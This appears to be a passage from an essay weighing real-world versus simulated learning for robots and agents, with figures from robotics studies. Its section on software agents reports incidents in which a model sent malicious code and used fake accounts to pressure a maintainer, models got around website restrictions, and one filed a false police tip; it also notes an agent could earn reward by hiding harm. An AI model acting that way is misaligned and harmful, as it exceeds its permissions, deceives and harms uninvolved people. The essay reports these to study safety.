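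Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, because better sensors give the model more detail to predict and other agents also become more complex. A model simulating a game of Go against a beginner can treat the opponent's moves as nearly random, but to simulate a game against the champion program AlphaZero, it has to reproduce AlphaZero's policy.

An agent can't have an exact model of an environment that contains it. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out, such a model would have to include the agent in full detail, so that part alone would be as big as the agent.

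Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn the idea into mathematics. Their agent is a program running inside a larger computation, so its surroundings always have more capacity than it does. They score it by its *interactivity*, which in practice is

interactivity = prediction error of a copy that stops learning − prediction error of the agent

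The agent scores well by moving on to experiences that it can learn to predict but that a frozen copy of itself would get wrong. This score is close to a curiosity reward for learning progress. An agent that stops learning predicts no better than its frozen copy and scores zero, so it can't be optimal.

That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of score, so it doesn't show that a robot scored on parcels has to keep learning. The experiments also show that continual learning is hard. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain their interactivity, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

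A more basic objection is that the remaining errors may not matter for the robot's decisions. The robot can't model every crystal in a patch of ice, but it can brake safely with a rough friction coefficient and a generous margin.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024). They observe that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a large enough learned simulator might eventually need no further practice. But models can also become alike because their training data has the same gaps, as with the robot's five braking models, which had trained only on dry paving.

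### Changing conditions and people who respond

Even a model that was accurate on the first day can become wrong. Suppose worn tyres lengthen the robot's stops from 0.35 to 0.55 metres. If the robot's prediction is the average of its last 10,000 stops and it adds each new one to that average, 100 stops on the worn tyres will change the prediction by only 2 millimetres. It can instead use the rule

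new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × (latest stop − old prediction)

Each stop then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 22 stops the prediction is off by about 2 centimetres. This is called *tracking*. The prediction never settles, though. If individual stops vary by 5 centimetres, the prediction keeps varying by about 1 centimetre, whereas the long average would barely move.

Silver and Sutton give three examples of change: a robot's part fails, a pandemic alters how people live, and a scientific discovery leads to new technology. A system with a fixed model may not notice any of these changes, while a learning agent can adapt to them.

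People make the problem harder because they change in response to the agent. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred steps out in front of the robot during its first week. Once people learn that it always stops, one in ten does. Recordings from before the robot arrived can't show this change. The robot now has to attempt ten times as many sudden stops, including on icy days when it can't stop in time. Engineers could add bolder pedestrians to the simulator, but they would need to watch people meet a robot on a street to know how bold to make them.

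Silver and Sutton think learning from people's reactions could make agents safer. An agent could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and users could correct a badly chosen reward over time. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would change its goal when people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

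This safeguard works for harm that people notice and can undo. It comes too late for the first pedestrian the robot badly injures. It also misses people who never complain, such as someone with poor balance who stops going out because of the robots. And if the agent is rewarded when people express less concern, it can earn that reward either by causing less harm or by hiding it.

### Robots that learned on hardware

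The claim that agents can practically learn from real consequences has gained a lot of support since 2022. That year, in *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran the Dreamer algorithm on real robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again. The robot learned a world model from its real movements and trained its policy in imagined rollouts, so the experiment also showed the idea behind Dyna working in the real world.

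More recent systems handle harder tasks, but they start from human demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It improves as follows:

1. Robots attempt a task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how long the robot will take to succeed from each situation.
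3. The policy trains on all the attempts, with a label that marks which actions turned out better than the second network expected.
4. At work, the policy always receives the label for good actions, so it favours those.

The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, and in one run they made coffee for 13 hours. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. On the hardest tasks, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Practice could also remove a specific fault. A robot that had often folded a shirt with its collar facing the wrong way got it right 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

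*RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges. The best policy that learned only from demonstrations succeeded 68% of the time on average. Practice in batches, with retraining between them, raised this to 92%, and a shorter period of live learning raised it to 100%. The project used 12.5 hours of demonstrations and about 85 hours of robot practice. The juicing robot then served customers in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure.

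| Training on hardware | Practice | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer, walking | About 1 hour | Walked after starting on its back | No demonstrations or resets |
| Amin and colleagues, folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Over 90% success, with 50% more successes per hour | Demonstrations, labels and resets |
| Amin and colleagues, assembling boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts | About 90% success at folding and labelling, with twice as many successes per hour | The same, plus corrections in some attempts |
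| Lei and colleagues, eight tasks | About 12 hours per task | 1,000 successes in 1,000 tests | Demonstrations, labels and resets |

The perfect score combines several tasks and two versions of the policy, so it doesn't mean that any one robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. For a task with 50 successes in 50 tests, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. For towel folding, where one version succeeded 250 times in a row, the limit is 1.2%. Success rates also fell when conditions changed. The policies averaged 90% on unfamiliar surfaces, materials and shapes without retraining, and the pouring robot succeeded only 60% of the time with a new container after one to three hours of extra training.

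Both teams measured success and speed, which don't show how much the robots broke while learning. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since a person can shake out a badly folded shirt and start again. Lei and colleagues still stopped some attempts early for safety. They began with demonstrations because they considered learning such tasks from scratch on hardware too expensive and unsafe. Resetting the scene after each attempt remains a bottleneck for them.

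Neither team rewarded its robots for curiosity. Amin and colleagues write that their robots explored mostly through randomness in the policy and human corrections, and they see room for better methods. These results therefore support learning by acting but provide little evidence about seeking out situations that a world model predicts badly.

The next step is to learn from many robots at once. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, says that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet whose robots contribute experience to one shared policy, because any single robot sees only a small part of the situations the fleet will encounter. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools data from 96 robots.

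Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 trips. A robot that makes 20 trips a day will encounter it about once every 500 days, while a fleet of 96 such robots will encounter it about every five days. All 96 robots can then learn from one accident, which is an advantage over each robot learning separately. However, if the fleet's shared policy has a dangerous flaw, all 96 robots have it until the owner corrects it.

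### Real and simulated practice compared

Training in simulation can also produce large gains on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In *πRL* (2025), a policy that had only imitated demonstrations failed completely at a real task. After practising in a simulator, with no real-world practice, it succeeded 40% of the time.

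We can't rank these methods against Lei and colleagues' results, because the robots, tasks and starting policies all differ. No published study appears to have compared the results of real and simulated practice on the same task with the same budget, let alone the harm from each.

A fair comparison should include the cost of building the simulator, as well as staff time and breakages. Suppose a simulator costs $100,000 and an hour of real practice costs $200. The same money would pay for 500 hours on the street, five times as much as Lei and colleagues needed for all their tasks. Real practice could easily be the better purchase for ordinary skills. But at three trips an hour, 500 hours is only 1,500 trips, so a simulator would still be better for known dangers that arise once in 10,000 trips.

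An experiment in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested PEARL, an agent that controls a building's heating and cooling and starts with no data about the building. PEARL spends its first three hours exploring, choosing the actions for which its reward predictions vary most across an ensemble. It then tries to cut emissions while keeping people comfortable. The thesis compared it over a year with an agent that had practised on the same building for ten years.

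The practised agent's emissions were 23% lower than the other agent's in one building, but only 2.5% and 1.3% lower in the other two. So ten years of rehearsal sometimes gave it little advantage over an agent that had three hours of exploration and a year of learning on the job. All the buildings were simulated, and the practised agent had rehearsed in an exact copy of the simulation it was tested in. The two agents also used different algorithms.

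The same experiment measured whether curiosity made PEARL's model more accurate by testing it on 100 sequences from another controller. The model became noticeably better than an untrained one only after 72 hours of exploration, and a model trained on data from a random walk never did. However, after three hours PEARL already controlled the buildings well, even though its model was inaccurate.

### Software agents with live access

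An agent's mistakes on real systems can affect people who never agreed to take part in its training. Two cases from 2026 show what can happen when software agents have live internet access.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that the attack did no harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic describes the model's conduct as severely dishonest.

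Anthropic then disclosed other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including US government agencies' sites, usually by getting around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. Fortune covered this in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026). The police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip.

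People were testing or using these agents, which were not exploring out of curiosity. The cases show the harm that errors can do when an agent has live access, but we can't tell from them whether a curiosity reward would make such errors more or less common.

The false tip raises a problem for the view that real consequences correct an agent. It had a real consequence, but for two months nobody connected that consequence with the agent, so nobody could have used it to correct the agent. An agent learns from its mistakes only if the results get back to it or to its developers.

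The July test also raises a problem for the rival view that a better world model would prevent harm. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. If it could predict the harm and attacked anyway, more accurate predictions would not have been enough to stop it.

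### The best reply on each side

Supporters of real-world learning can answer the safety objection by pointing out that a simulator may only postpone a mistake. If the robot's model is wrong about black ice and the simulator doesn't include any, the mistake will first happen in service, at full speed and perhaps with 96 robots at once. It would be safer for one slow robot to make that mistake early, with its engineers watching. Silver and Sutton add that real trials take time, which may limit how quickly an AI system can improve itself.

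Supporters of simulation can reply that an agent which never stops learning is hard to test. If the robot passes its safety tests on Monday and learns from its deliveries all week, by Friday its policy is no longer the one that was tested. Continual learning can also replace a good habit with a bad one, especially if a careless action goes unpunished many times before it causes an accident.

Yang makes a more technical objection about slow feedback. Training systems often continue to update the policy while they wait for the results of earlier actions. To learn from an old result, they have to weight it by

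probability of the action under the new policy / probability of the action under the old policy

Suppose each update makes an action 10% more likely. After 20 updates, an old result from that action has a weight of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so a few such results can dominate the training. Common algorithms limit the weight, but they may then learn almost nothing from those results. Yang notes that the most important actions are often rare and slow to show results, so this problem affects them most. Software agents also pose a further risk, because one that practises in a live account can do things nobody can reverse, such as moving someone's money.

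Both sides accept that some real data is necessary. They disagree most about rare, severe harm, which an agent practicing in the real world may discover too late and a simulator may leave out.

### Mixed schemes

Engineers who train robots on hardware already combine the two approaches. Lei and colleagues started from demonstrations and reserved live learning for the last few failures. As and colleagues suggest that the safe policies from which their agent starts exploring could come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The delivery robot's owner could combine them like this:

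1. Train the robot in a simulator and on other robots' logs, then correct the simulator with a few slow slides on real ice.
2. Put the robot in service on one flat route at low speed, with a person ready to stop it.
3. Record every trip, and have that person label failures and correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the world model and the policy on all the data, and test the new version before it replaces the old one.
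5. Allow a higher speed or a new route only after enough trips have gone well.

Retraining in batches answers much of the objection about testing, because the policy doesn't change between tests. Amin and colleagues worked in batches for convenience. They also started each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, to keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

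To be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 1,000 ends in failure, the owner needs to see about 3,000 trips with no failures. At 20 trips a day per robot, this takes one robot 150 days and a fleet of 96 robots less than two days. But the fleet can't learn about ice from two days of trips in July, so the count should start again when the weather changes.

Curiosity fits best at the beginning of this scheme, when the robot can use it to choose which slides to try in an empty yard. On the street, the robot would only record outcomes it did not predict.

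The supervisor can't prevent every accident. If the robot starts braking from 2 metres a second on ice, one metre from the kerb, it will reach the road in about 0.6 seconds. Hardly anyone could react in that time, and the robot is already braking as hard as the ice allows. From 1 metre a second, it would stop in about half a metre. In the first weeks of service, the low speed limit would do more to prevent this accident than the supervisor could.
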